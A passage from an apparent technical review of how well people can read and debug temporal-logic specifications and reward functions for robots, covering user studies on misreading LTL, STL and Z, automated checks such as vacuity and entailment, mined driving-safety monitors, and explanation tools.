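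Some reward models write a critique of the answer instead of only scoring it. Wu considers critiques more expressive and interpretable than bare numbers, but this doesn't establish that people who read critiques find faults in the reward model. In some designs, one output layer produces the score and another produces the critique, so the two can disagree. For example, a critique may praise an answer's accuracy when the answer's length raised the score. Hand-made inputs, which were also used in CoinFlipGoal, can test this directly. A researcher can pad the answer with empty sentences and see whether the score goes up.

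Researchers could also alter the internal activity that tracks an answer's length and see whether the score changes, which is the same test the utility probes need.

Developers can also give a judging model readable written principles, such as "be honest" or "don't cause needless offence". A logical formula has a definite verdict on every trace once someone has defined its propositions, but "needless offence" has no such definition. The judging model has to interpret it for each answer, and another model, or a new version of the same one, may interpret it differently. Developers therefore have to test the judge to find out what it rewards, since the principle shows only what they intended.

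Rules that a program can check come closer to logical specifications. Wu cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers used rules about the accuracy and format of its answers. A person can read such a rule and predict how it will score an answer, but its scope is narrow. A rule that awards 1 for a correct final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, and it can't measure whether an essay is fair.

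## Experiments with people who read formulas

A rule that awards 1 point for a correct final answer is easy to apply to a single answer. It is harder to notice that the rule also rewards lucky guesses, because the reader has to think of answers that nobody has shown them. Logical formulas present the same difficulty. In experiments, people with some training can usually explain a short formula or check it against one run. Accuracy is much lower in experiments that ask people to decide whether every run a formula allows is acceptable.

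Suppose an algorithm has inferred G(¬lava) ∧ F(charge) from watching the wet robot. A researcher could test a reader's understanding with any of these tasks:

| Task | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the formula | What does it mean? | The robot never touches lava, and it charges at some point. |
| Check one trace | Does a robot that charges at step 4, still wet, satisfy it? | Yes |
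| Judge every trace | Is every run that satisfies it one that the designer wants? | No, because the robot may charge wet. |

A reader can paraphrase this formula perfectly, check any trace correctly and still miss the fault. If $W$ is the set of runs that the designer would accept, judging the formula $\phi$ means deciding whether

$$\tau \models \phi \ \Rightarrow\ \tau \in W \quad \text{for every run } \tau$$

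One counterexample is enough to show a fault, but the reader has to find it. With four possible moves at each step, there are over a million sequences of ten moves, too many for a person to check one by one. Checking a single trace is useful once someone has seen the robot misbehave, but to find a fault before that happens, the reader has to judge the whole set.

### Misreading linear temporal logic

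*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports on two years of research into how people misunderstand LTL. Two of the researchers had earlier attended a talk on robot planning whose short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They began by having 90 students write questions for one another, and kept the ones that exposed the most misconceptions. They put these questions to 57 students in a later run of the same applied logic course, to 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and to 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel of red, green and blue lights, or a toy locomotive.

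| Group | Wrong when turning a formula into English | Wrong when turning English into a formula | Errors in checking a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% | at least 12% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% | at least 3% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% | at least 14% |

The last column is a minimum because it counts only the errors that the researchers could match to a misconception. The rates probably overstate how often people misread LTL in general, since the questions had already proved tricky. On the other hand, the formulas were much shorter than a real specification.

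The until operator caused the most trouble for readers. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud took "red U green" to allow a run in which red stays on forever and green never comes on. Someone who makes this mistake would misread the wet robot's drying clause in the same way. Others thought red has to go off when green comes on, which the formula doesn't require. Both misreadings also appeared among the researchers. The first example in *Eventually, Understanding*, a presentation by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) on using the catalogue of misconceptions, is a choice between two readings of "x U y" that differ only in whether x must become false.

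Another common error was to treat a rule about the present as a rule about all time. One item asked for a translation of

$$red \rightarrow X\,X\,X\,red$$

which means that if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps from now. Eight answers from the 57 students, four from the researchers and four from the think-aloud group turned this into a rule that applies whenever the red light is on. The formula has no G in front of it, so it places no restriction on a light that comes on later. A person who reads formulas this way would overlook the weakness in Shah and colleagues' template, whose ordering clause applies only from the start of the run.

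A writing item asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A typical wrong answer was

$$F(red \wedge X\,G\,\neg red)$$

The formula describes a red state followed by permanent darkness, but a light that goes on, off, on and then off for good also satisfies it, because F can apply to the last red state instead of the first. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). Four of the researchers' answers, like this one, rested on the assumption that F applies to the first suitable state, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A colleague who reviews the formula with that assumption will approve it.

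Replacing symbols with English words can introduce new errors. The students used a language called Electrum, whose keyword for X was originally *after*. Some of them wrote "red after not red", as one would in English, to mean that red is followed by its absence. In Electrum, *after* applies only to what follows it, and the language silently inserted an "and" between the two parts, which produced a legal formula with the wrong meaning. The researchers switched to *next_state*, and the maintainers of the related language Alloy agreed to restrict the silent "and".

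### Readers with less training, and runs that end

The same research group later tested five more sets of people. In Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, the first three groups in the table below answered questions about finite traces, and the others about ordinary LTL:

| Group | People | Wrong when checking a trace | Wrong when turning a formula into English | Wrong when turning English into a formula |
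|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course about self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| The same course, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers around a symposium on finite-trace logic | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Embedded-systems students who had read only a textbook | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same class after a lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, and many of the researchers answered in a hurry at the symposium, so the table can't show that the students on the agents course understood more than the researchers did. The order of difficulty was the same in each group, though, with checking a trace easiest and writing a formula hardest.

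The students who had only a textbook are the closest of these groups to an ordinary person who has to inspect a robot's rules. They got almost half of their paraphrases wrong, although they had just two formulas to paraphrase and neither contained *until*. Some beginners thought that X X red means the red light is on now and for the next two steps, when it refers only to the state two steps ahead. When this group was asked to write that red can't stay on for three states in a row, eight of the answers were G ¬(X X X red), which bans the red light from step 3 onwards.

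The finite-trace questions exposed a different problem, which matters for robots because their recorded runs end. Consider

$$G(red \rightarrow X(\neg red \wedge X\,red))$$

On an infinite run, this means that once the red light comes on, it alternates between on and off forever. On a finite run, the formula fails if the light ever comes on, because every red state needs another one two steps later and the run eventually stops. Seven answers instead gave the condition that the run must have at least three states. The reader therefore has to know whether the writer meant finite or infinite runs, which the formula doesn't indicate. Similarly, the meaning of a reward function depends on a discount factor that the function doesn't show, although formulas have fewer settings of this kind.

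### Drawing conclusions from Z

Research on how people reason with specifications began before the interest in learned formulas. Much of it concerns Z, a notation that uses set theory and logic to describe the state of a program before and after each operation. In the 1990s, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot reported on four experiments in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*. The experiments involved a total of 120 people who knew some Z, had training in logic, and had used Z for an average of 4.6 years.

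In the experiment on if-then statements, 40 people each worked on 16 problems. Half of the participants saw rules about coloured shapes, and half saw rules about realistic systems. In one problem, a nuclear reactor's status is not OK if its cooler is above the maximum temperature. Participants learned that the status was not OK and had to choose what followed about the temperature. The correct answer is "nothing", because the rule doesn't exclude other causes.

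People were right 98% of the time when they only had to apply a rule forwards, from a hot cooler to a bad status, and 83% of the time when they had to reason backwards, from a good status to a cooler that isn't too hot. Two other kinds of problem, including the one above, have no valid conclusion, but many participants drew one anyway. Vinter and colleagues report averages of 85% for problems like the one above and 73% for the other kind, which starts from a cooler that isn't too hot. These two figures are probably swapped, because Vinter and colleagues treat problems like the one above as harder in both their discussion and their statistical model.

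Such errors can hide a fault in a robot's rules. A designer who reads G(obstacle → stop) may assume that the robot keeps moving when there is no obstacle. The formula does not require this, so a robot that never moves also satisfies it.

Rewriting a rule can make it much easier to use without changing its meaning. In a missile example, one version of the specification says "if the current position is not the target, the report is a miss", and another says "if the report is a hit, the current position is the target". The two are equivalent because every report is either a hit or a miss. Someone who knows that the report was a hit has to reason backwards with the first version and forwards with the second. Based on the coefficients that Vinter and colleagues report, a novice would fail to draw the right conclusion about 21% of the time with the first version and 3% with the second. For an expert,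 the figures are about 4% and 0.5%. These are rough predictions, since the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in people's answers, but they suggest that formulas vary too much to be called readable or unreadable as a whole.

Realistic content helped in this experiment, with 90% correct against 79% for coloured shapes. In the other three experiments, people often did better with abstract material. Familiar words can lead people to use knowledge that the specification doesn't contain. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification*, a report on reasoning about "all" and "some" in Z, likewise concludes that many everyday errors carry over into the formal notation. Vinter (1998), *Evaluating formal specifications*, examines the same question.

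More experienced users made fewer mistakes, but the mistakes were systematic. In a pilot study, every participant mistranslated the same simple piece of Z into English in the same way. Asking a second person to review a formula helps little if both people are inclined to make the same error.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, also treat formal specifications as difficult to read and work with, and blame poor comprehensibility. Their participants were students on a specification and verification course. According to Siu and colleagues, these students were correct 89% of the time on the symbols of Z, 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations. They were less accurate when they had to work out the consequences of the notation than when they had to recognise it.

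### Judging every run in capture the flag

Before running their own experiment, Siu and colleagues checked what evidence researchers give when they call temporal logic interpretable. A database search covering 2012 to 2022 returned 38 papers, of which 25 made some form of this claim. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on people other than its authors.

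Siu, Leahy and Mann then recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. The participants learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, studied the STL symbols and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed a starting map and a specification for the blue team's plans. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. The possible answers were:

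- valid, meaning that every plan satisfying the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- invalid, because some plans that satisfy it allow blue to lose.

An invented example shows what the task demands. Blue starts at home, 6 steps from the flag, and has this specification:

$$G_{[0,20]}(\neg tagged)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,12]}(flag)\ \wedge\ F_{[0,20]}(home)$$

In English, the specification is that blue avoids being tagged for 20 steps, reaches the flag by step 12 and is at home at some point by step 20. The right answer is that some allowed plans don't win, even though this sounds like a description of winning. Blue is at home at step 0, which already satisfies the last clause, so blue can walk to the flag and stay there. Replacing the last two clauses with $F_{[0,12]}(flag \wedge F_{[0,8]}(home))$ requires blue to come home after reaching the flag, which makes the specification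 valid. If the flag were 15 steps away, no plan could satisfy either version.

Participants answered an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33%. Half of the cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would score about 50%, slightly more than the average participant scored.

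The 45% average somewhat understates how well people could tell good specifications from bad ones, because someone who recognised that a specification was invalid still had to choose the right reason. Some participants were also clearly much better at the task than others. If everyone had the same 45% chance on every case, luck alone would spread the scores by about 9 points, less than half the spread the researchers observed.

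Siu and colleagues showed participants the specifications as raw formulas, as English translations with a separate line for each proposition, or as decision trees of the propositions. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. If the formats came up equally often, each accounted for roughly 600 answers, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points.

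This result makes it unlikely that unfamiliar symbols are the main obstacle. In the invented example, the fault is as hard to see in the English version as in the formula, because both are accurate and the reader has to notice that "at some point by step 20" includes the beginning.

Complexity made no significant difference either, although people did slightly worse on more complex specifications. These had between 17 and 49 symbols, so the experiment can't show how people would cope with much longer ones.

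### Accepting faulty formulas with confidence

Participants were right significantly more often than wrong about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right, by an even larger margin. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people stop looking once they find one plan that satisfies the specification and wins. In the invented example, going to the flag and coming home is such a plan, but finding it doesn't show that every other plan that satisfies the specification also wins.

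This bias is worse for debugging than random error would be. Suppose a designer reviews 100 inferred formulas, of which 20 are faulty. The designer accepts 65% of the sound formulas and 60% of the faulty ones, and rejects another 25% of the faulty ones for the right reason. These rates are invented, but they would produce the 45% average if half the cases were sound and half faulty. The designer accepts 52 sound formulas and 12 faulty ones, so the review reduces the share of faulty formulas only from 20% to about 19%.

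The tendency to accept also shows up in simpler tasks. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace-checking answers from the 2022 study of LTL misconceptions. Participants generally gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the difference was significant in every case except one survey round's answers for traces that did not satisfy their formula. Recognising a mismatch seems to be harder than recognising a match, even when the reader has only one trace to check.

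Participants were only negligibly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods scored better, but the correlation between familiarity and accuracy was only 0.28. They were also very confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A designer therefore can't rely on an expert's confidence to decide which formulas to recheck.

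The thirteen experts were a small group and new to the game. Siu and colleagues point out that formal-methods researchers seldom check specifications by hand, and that people whose jobs involve finding ways to break rules, such as auditors, might do better. The participants also judged someone else's specifications in a single sitting, with small payments for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones. A robotics engineer who knows the machine and is responsible for its failures may read more carefully.

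The experiment was easier than real debugging in one way, because everyone knew exactly what the blue team wanted, whereas the designer of the wet robot has to realise that charging while wet is a problem before looking for a run in which it happens. The experiment also counted a specification as valid if every plan it allowed would win, however many good plans it ruled out. It therefore didn't test whether people can spot a formula that is too strict, like the inferred table-setting rule that required placing the fork before the spoon.

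### Asking readers for examples

If people accept a faulty formula because they stop at the first good run, making them look for more runs might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory. They recruited 55 people and gave each ten specifications with maps. To win, a blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants answered yes or no to whether each specification guaranteed a win.

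A control group only had to answer, while the other participants first had to draw runs on the map. To answer "valid" they needed three runs that satisfied the specification and won, and to answer "invalid" they needed one that satisfied it and lost. For some of these participants, software checked each run against the specification and rejected any that broke it. The others got no feedback.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
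|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All the groups beat the 50% expected from random guessing, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. Drawing runs made people spend roughly twice as long but didn't clearly improve their judgement.

The main statistical test contains a misprint. The published paper and the preprint both give F(2, 42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453, but that F corresponds to a p of about 0.92. An F of 0.804 would give 0.45, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. The degrees of freedom also imply 45 people, but the participant counts leave 43 after exclusions. Recalculating F from the rounded averages and standard deviations gives about 0.4. None of these values is close to statistically significant, so the conclusion is the same whichever is right.

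The group with feedback scored 5 points higher than the control group, but with about 15 people in each, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The lack of significance therefore doesn't show that drawing runs is useless. A larger study, or one with several training sessions, might find a benefit.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the submitted runs broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some were one step too late, and others left whole clauses unsatisfied. The people who submitted these runs had misunderstood the formula or stopped trying.

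Other participants understood the formula and still misjudged it. People who drew runs that satisfied a valid specification were more likely to answer correctly, but when the specification was invalid, wrong answers more often came with runs that satisfied it. A faulty specification can allow many winning runs, so a participant could correctly draw three of them and conclude that the specification was valid. The requirement to give three good examples may have encouraged this mistake. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that drawing runs may focus people on a small part of what the specification allows.

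One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was suicidal and trying to get tagged. If the rules prevented that, the participant checked whether the robot could still fail to reach the target in time. This approach searches directly for a counterexample and doesn't require a list of good runs. The researchers suggest training people to look for counterexamples or having software generate them.

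The second experiment did not confirm the affirmation bias. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did familiarity with formal methods. This may be because there were fewer participants and cases, or because the two-answer format made it easier to reject a specification, since people no longer had to say which kind of fault it had.

### Why 65% is not an improvement on 45%

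Across all groups, accuracy in the second experiment was 65%, and it is tempting to conclude that people had got better at reading specifications. The two figures come from different tests. One simple correction treats a person as knowing the answers to some cases and guessing evenly on the rest. If $a$ is the accuracy and $k$ the number of possible answers, the share of cases the person knows is

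$$\frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues, all groups | Hurley and colleagues, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 45% | 65% | 62% |
| Accuracy corrected for guessing | 18% | 30% | 24% |

The correction narrows the gap from 20 points to about 12, and other differences between the experiments could explain the rest. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, while the 45% covers everyone who completed the first experiment. The second game was simpler because blue didn't have to bring anything home, though its specifications were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols. The correction is also crude because it assumes that people guess evenly, and those who lean towards "valid" don't. Only groups within the same experiment can be compared fairly, and the differences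 between them were small and uncertain.

The same caution applies when comparing these scores with those for LTL. Trained students checked single traces with few errors, and a mixed group of volunteers and experts judged whole sets of runs badly, but the two groups also differed in training and used different logics. No experiment described here gave the same people all the tasks. Judging every run is probably the hardest task because it includes the others. To find a bad run that a formula allows, a person must understand the formula and check at least one trace against it.

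### The missing comparison with rewards

No participant in these experiments debugged the same task from both a logical specification and a reward function. The experiments on Z, LTL and STL showed participants no reward functions, and Sanneman and Shah's experiments on explaining rewards compared only ways of presenting rewards. The closest studies compare one formal language with another, and Greenman and colleagues cite two that include LTL or similar logics.

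The existing scores can't substitute for a direct comparison. Sanneman and colleagues' path score gives partial credit to someone who misses the wet robot's only fault, but in the capture-the-flag experiments, someone who misses a specification's only fault gets no credit for that case.

With a reward and a known map, the reader looks for the run with the highest return, since that is what a well-trained agent will do, whereas with a formula the reader looks for the worst run it allows. On a small map, the reward may therefore be easier to debug. Comparing the wet robot's two routes exposes the fault, but the inferred formula does not reveal it. On a large map, or across many maps, finding the best run could be harder than finding the worst allowed one, though both of these claims are untested guesses.

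A fair experiment would give participants both versions of the wet robot's goal, in varied order and with equal training in each. Both versions would use the same vocabulary and state any discount factor. The second version would need a different but equally difficult fault, so that participants couldn't find it from memory. Participants would say whether the robot might do something its designer doesn't want, describe the run and rate their confidence. Some versions would need to have no fault, because otherwise a participant who always reported one would get full marks.

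The participants would then repair the goal, and the researchers would test each repair on a map that nobody had seen. People in the experiments on reading formulas translated, checked or judged formulas but were never asked to correct a faulty one, so those experiments provide no evidence on whether a person who finds a fault can fix it without creating another.

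## Debugging formulas with machine checks and explanations

The people in those experiments judged each formula by reading it or by sketching runs on a map. Designers have a better option. Because a formula has an exact meaning, they can use a program to check precisely what it allows, such as whether it rules out charging while wet. The strongest reply to the poor reading results is that a designer who can't see the fault in a formula may still find it by testing, as programmers do with code they can't check by eye.

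The table lists five common checks. Each has a rough counterpart for rewards.

| Check | Question about a formula | Nearest question about a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Can any run satisfy all the clauses? | What is the best possible return, and what does the agent do to get it? |
| Entailment | Does every run that satisfies the formula obey a given rule? | Does the best policy obey that rule? |
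| Vacuity | Does a clause hold only because the situation it covers never arises? | Does a term in the reward ever affect behaviour? |
| Counterexample search | Does the formula allow a run that the designer rejects? | Does the designer reject the run with the highest return? |
| Monitoring | Does this recorded run break the formula, and at which step? | What return did this run earn? |

### Satisfiability

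To check whether a formula is satisfiable, a program translates it into an automaton and looks for a run that the automaton accepts. The wet robot's full formula is satisfiable. But without a map, the program may find a run in which the robot is dry and on the charger from the first step, which shows only that the formula's clauses don't contradict one another.

The check is more useful with a map. On the map without a dryer, the program reports that no run satisfies the formula. It can then look for a minimal unsolvable subset, which is a set of goals that the robot can't achieve together but could if any one of them were dropped. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses these subsets to explain to people why a plan is impossible.

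The drying clause is unsolvable by itself because the robot can never become dry, though the designer would probably expect it to conflict with the charging clause. If the designer rewrites the drying clause as G¬(wet ∧ charge), "never charge while wet", the program reports the expected conflict with F(charge), and dropping either one resolves it.

A reward function can't fail this check, because some policy always has the highest return. With a penalty of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, that return is −10 on the same map. The number doesn't show that the robot wanders for ever, so the designer has to look at the behaviour. Calculating the return takes little computation on a small map. A 10 × 10 grid with a wet-or-dry flag has 200 states, so 100 sweeps over them with four actions each take 80,000 small updates. If the robot acts on camera images, the designer has to train an agent to get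 the same answer.

For formulas, building the automaton takes the most computation, and its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) cites this worst case for finite traces. Its tool searches recordings of an agent for clips that match a logical query, and translating a query into an automaton took about 1.2 seconds on average over ten queries.

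### Entailment

To test whether a formula $\phi$ implies a rule $\psi$, a program searches for a run that satisfies $\phi \wedge \neg\psi$. If no such run exists, every run that satisfies the formula obeys the rule.

Suppose the designer asks whether the wet robot's full formula implies G¬(wet ∧ charge). The program may first return a run in which the robot is wet, dry and charging at once, because it treats *wet* and *dry* as unrelated facts. Once the designer adds G(dry ↔ ¬wet), the search finds no counterexample, so the formula rules out wet charging on every map.

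The reverse test is more revealing. "Never charge while wet" doesn't imply the drying clause, because a robot that stays wet for ever and never charges obeys the first and breaks the second. Given that *dry* means "not wet", the drying clause is equivalent to two requirements:

$$G\,\neg(wet \wedge charge)\ \wedge\ G\,F\,dry$$

The designer wanted the first requirement. The until operator added the second, that the robot must always become dry again at some point. A robot that dries off, charges, and then rolls back into the water and stays there violates the formula, although the designer may not mind.

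Entailment checks also catch mistakes like those people made with if-then rules in Z. For example, someone might assume that G(obstacle → stop) keeps the robot moving when the way is clear. Checking whether each clause follows from the others finds redundant clauses. A rule to sound an alarm after charging while wet, for instance, already follows from a ban on charging while wet.

The formula inferred from the wet robot, G(¬lava) ∧ F(charge), immediately fails the entailment check for wet charging, but such a check finds an omission only if the designer can state the missing rule. A team could, however, keep a list of rules from earlier projects and test every new formula against it.

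To check a reward, the designer can calculate the best return over all policies and the best return over policies that obey the rule. Under the wet robot's original reward, these are 6 and 3, so breaking the rule earns more. With a penalty of 4, the best return is 3 for policies that obey the rule and 2 for policies that break it, though this holds only on this map and without discounting. The comparison also covers only the best policies. An agent that charges while wet on 10% of its runs lowers its expected return by only 0.1, and training may not remove such a small loss.

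### Vacuity

If a team always starts the robot dry on a map without water, every test run satisfies the drying clause vacuously. To detect this, a program replaces the part of the clause after the arrow with *false*. The result, G(wet → false), means "the robot is never wet". If the runs also satisfy this stricter clause, the part that was replaced had no effect on the original result.

Hardware engineers encountered this problem early. Amitai and colleagues cite, among other work on it, a 1994 paper on verifying a microprocessor and a 1997 paper by Beer and colleagues at IBM on detecting vacuity efficiently.

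An early version of ASQ-IT's own query language shows how easily the problem arises. Users could describe a clip by its starting state, its end state and the actions it must not contain, and the template turned this into:

$$start \rightarrow (\neg disallowed\ U\ end)$$

Someone who wanted clips of a frog crossing a river without turning back would fill in the three parts. But any clip that doesn't begin at the river satisfies the formula as printed, including one of a frog sitting on the road. The later templates avoid this by joining the starting state to the rest with "and".

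The replacement test misses some uninformative results. If the only route to the charger runs through the dryer, a robot that starts wet will be dry when it charges, regardless of what it has learned. The stricter clause fails, so the test reports no vacuity. Comparing the robot with one that moves at random would expose the problem.

When a reward is made of named terms, a designer can log how much each term contributes. If a penalty for charging wet never applies during training, it is untested, and the designer can see this in the log with almost no extra work. This logging isn't possible when a single neural network produces the whole reward. A term can also apply on every run and still have no effect on behaviour. For example, a penalty of 2 lowers the return for charging wet to 4, which is still higher than the 3 for drying first. To detect this, the designer has to remove one term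 at a time and solve or train again each time.

### Counterexamples and repairs

Even if the designer hasn't stated a rule, a program can show them runs that the formula allows, and they can judge whether the runs are acceptable. The choice of runs matters a lot. On the original map, the shortest run that satisfies the inferred formula is the 4-step run in which the robot charges while wet, so a program that starts with the shortest run exposes the fault immediately.

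The shortest run that satisfies the full formula is the harmless 7-step route. A wider search would also find runs in which the robot takes 10,000 steps to reach the charger, or leaves after one step there, because F(charge) only requires the robot to be at the charger at some point. The designer might then add a deadline or a minimum charging time.

A program can also go through the circumstances of an event systematically, such as charging while wet and charging while dry. Three other yes-or-no facts give up to eight combinations, but ten give up to 1,024, so someone has to choose which ones to look at.

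Winning was defined exactly in the capture-the-flag experiments, so a program could have found the losing runs that people missed. The wet robot's designer has no exact definition of success for a program to check.

The same search can test a repair. After adding the drying clause, the designer can search for runs that the old formula allowed and the new one forbids. The first result will probably be a robot charging while wet, which the clause was meant to forbid. If the designer then excludes wet charging and searches again, the program returns a run in which the robot charges while dry and later stays in the water. The new formula forbids this run too, although the designer may have wanted to allow it.

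Given a reward and a known map, a program can show the designer the run with the highest return. For the wet robot, this is the faulty 4-step run, so the designer can see the fault without having thought of water beforehand. Repairs are harder to test because a new penalty may work on one map and fail on another.

### Monitoring recorded runs

A monitor checks a run one step at a time and reports when a clause fails. On the wet robot's 4-step run, it can't reject the drying clause before step 4 because the robot could still have dried off. While a run continues, a monitor can refute G(¬lava) but can't confirm it, since the robot could still reach lava. The reverse is true of F(charge), because the robot could still charge later. Under finite-trace logic, each formula is either true or false once the recording ends, so a recording that stops at step 3 counts as a failure to charge even if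 the robot charged a second later.

Monitoring is cheap. ASQ-IT's search reads each recording at most twice and took about 0.2 seconds per query.

Adding up the rewards in a recording is just as easy, but less helpful when the reward is wrong, since the wet robot's faulty run earns more than the correct one. A step-by-step log of −1, −1, −1 and +9 doesn't reveal the fault either. A monitor for the inferred formula would also pass the faulty run, so formulas are better for monitoring only once somebody has written the right clause.

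### Safety monitors mined from driving simulations

In hardware verification, engineers usually write the formulas they check. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) instead learned formulas that warn of danger in a self-driving car. They tested the method on two simulated driving tasks, so the results are evidence about the method, not about industrial practice.

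In one task, a car uses a camera to follow another car, and a dark object by the road can mislead it. A run is unsafe if the distance between the cars falls to 5 or rises to 15. The following car can't measure this distance directly, so the algorithm searches for an STL formula that uses what the car can observe, such as the number of black pixels in the camera image, to predict an unsafe distance 100 simulation steps ahead.

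The search starts with a random formula of at most seven operators and conditions, then repeatedly replaces a random part of it. It keeps improvements and sometimes keeps a worse formula, though less often as the search goes on. The score penalises misclassified runs, with an extra penalty if a formula misclassifies more than 70% of either the safe or the unsafe runs. The extra penalty matters because only about 15% of the training runs were unsafe, so a formula that accepts every run would classify about 85% of them correctly.

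The final monitor adds up the robustness of ten formulas and raises an alarm if the total isn't positive. Nesterini and colleagues compared it with three earlier methods on 400 new runs, 69 of them unsafe:

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short STL formulas | 53 | 95% | 16 hours |
| Vote among decision trees | 0 | 83% | 1 hour |
| STL formulas from decision trees | 0 | 83% | under a second |
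| STL formulas by enumeration | 2 | 80% | 1.8 hours |

The third method returned the formula *true*. The fourth returned a formula that required a variable to be at least its own lowest value. Both formulas are easy to read but useless. A vacuity check would expose them, but measuring accuracy wouldn't always do so. In the second task, where a car must avoid traffic cones, the method that returned *true* was 94% accurate. The new method was 93% accurate, but it caught 96% of the unsafe runs.

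The useful formulas are short, but even these are easy to misread. One of them is:

$$F_{[321,\infty)}\,G\,(black < 37.6)$$

Nesterini and colleagues explain the formula as requiring the number of black pixels to remain below 38 after at least 321 steps. On any recording long enough, the formula holds exactly when the last image has fewer than 38 black pixels, because F can apply to any later step, including the last one, where "always from now on" covers only that step. A reader of the explanation would probably imagine a limit that applies from step 321 onwards. Amitai and colleagues use the same pattern of F followed by G on purpose, to mean that a clip ends with the car in a particular lane.

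A program that compares formulas over finite recordings could confirm that the two versions are equivalent, and a designer would find the shorter one much easier to judge. Nesterini and colleagues simplified another mined formula by hand, removing a clause about the number of orange pixels being negative. They judged readability themselves and plan to test it with people who did not help choose the vocabulary.

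### Explanations that answer questions

Other tools let people ask about an agent's behaviour without writing formulas. In ASQ-IT, users choose from menus a starting situation, an end situation and a condition in between. For example, a user can ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The software translates the choices into LTL for finite traces and displays up to four matching clips at a time.

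Amitai and colleagues first trained 40 members of the public for about ten minutes, then asked them to match queries with clips and written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. About 90% of the answers were right on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition in the middle. These results are far better than those for raw formulas, but the queries were also much simpler.

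The second experiment tested whether people could find a fault. A simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of this and had to identify the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which selects important-looking clips automatically.

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. If the tools were equally good, a difference at least this large in favour of ASQ-IT would still occur about 32% of the time. The changes in users' answers are more informative than the final score. Before using the tools on this fault, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users and two of the eight ASQ-IT users had proposed the right trigger. Three of those four HIGHLIGHTS users then switched to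 a vaguer answer. They complained that they couldn't call up clips to test an idea, whereas ASQ-IT users could.

This is the only user study of explanations described here in which people looked for a fault. It suggests that logical queries can help, but the participants already knew that a fault existed and what the car did wrong. Nobody in the study used a reward function.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) tested whether summaries help people understand teams of robots that act independently. The summaries show which robots complete each task and which tasks must come first. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the summaries, compared with 3.1 with a separate diagram for each robot. They rated the summaries higher for completeness, but not significantly higher on the other six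 measures, including how well they felt they understood.

In a second study, 21 people read answers to questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" To produce each answer, software finds a short Boolean formula that separates the situations in which the robots do the task from those in which they don't, then translates it into English. If the order of two tasks is uncertain, the answer says that one *may* need to come first. People predicted the robots' behaviour much better with these answers than with answers from an older method, which mentioned only definite conditions. Part of that gain was to be expected, because the older answers left out information that the predictions could depend on.

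Boggess and colleagues measured people's comprehension and prediction in a study with four robots and four tasks, but they did not plant faults for people to find. In a simulated warehouse with 19 tasks, an explanation contained 153 uncertain conditions and no definite ones, so it would be of little use.

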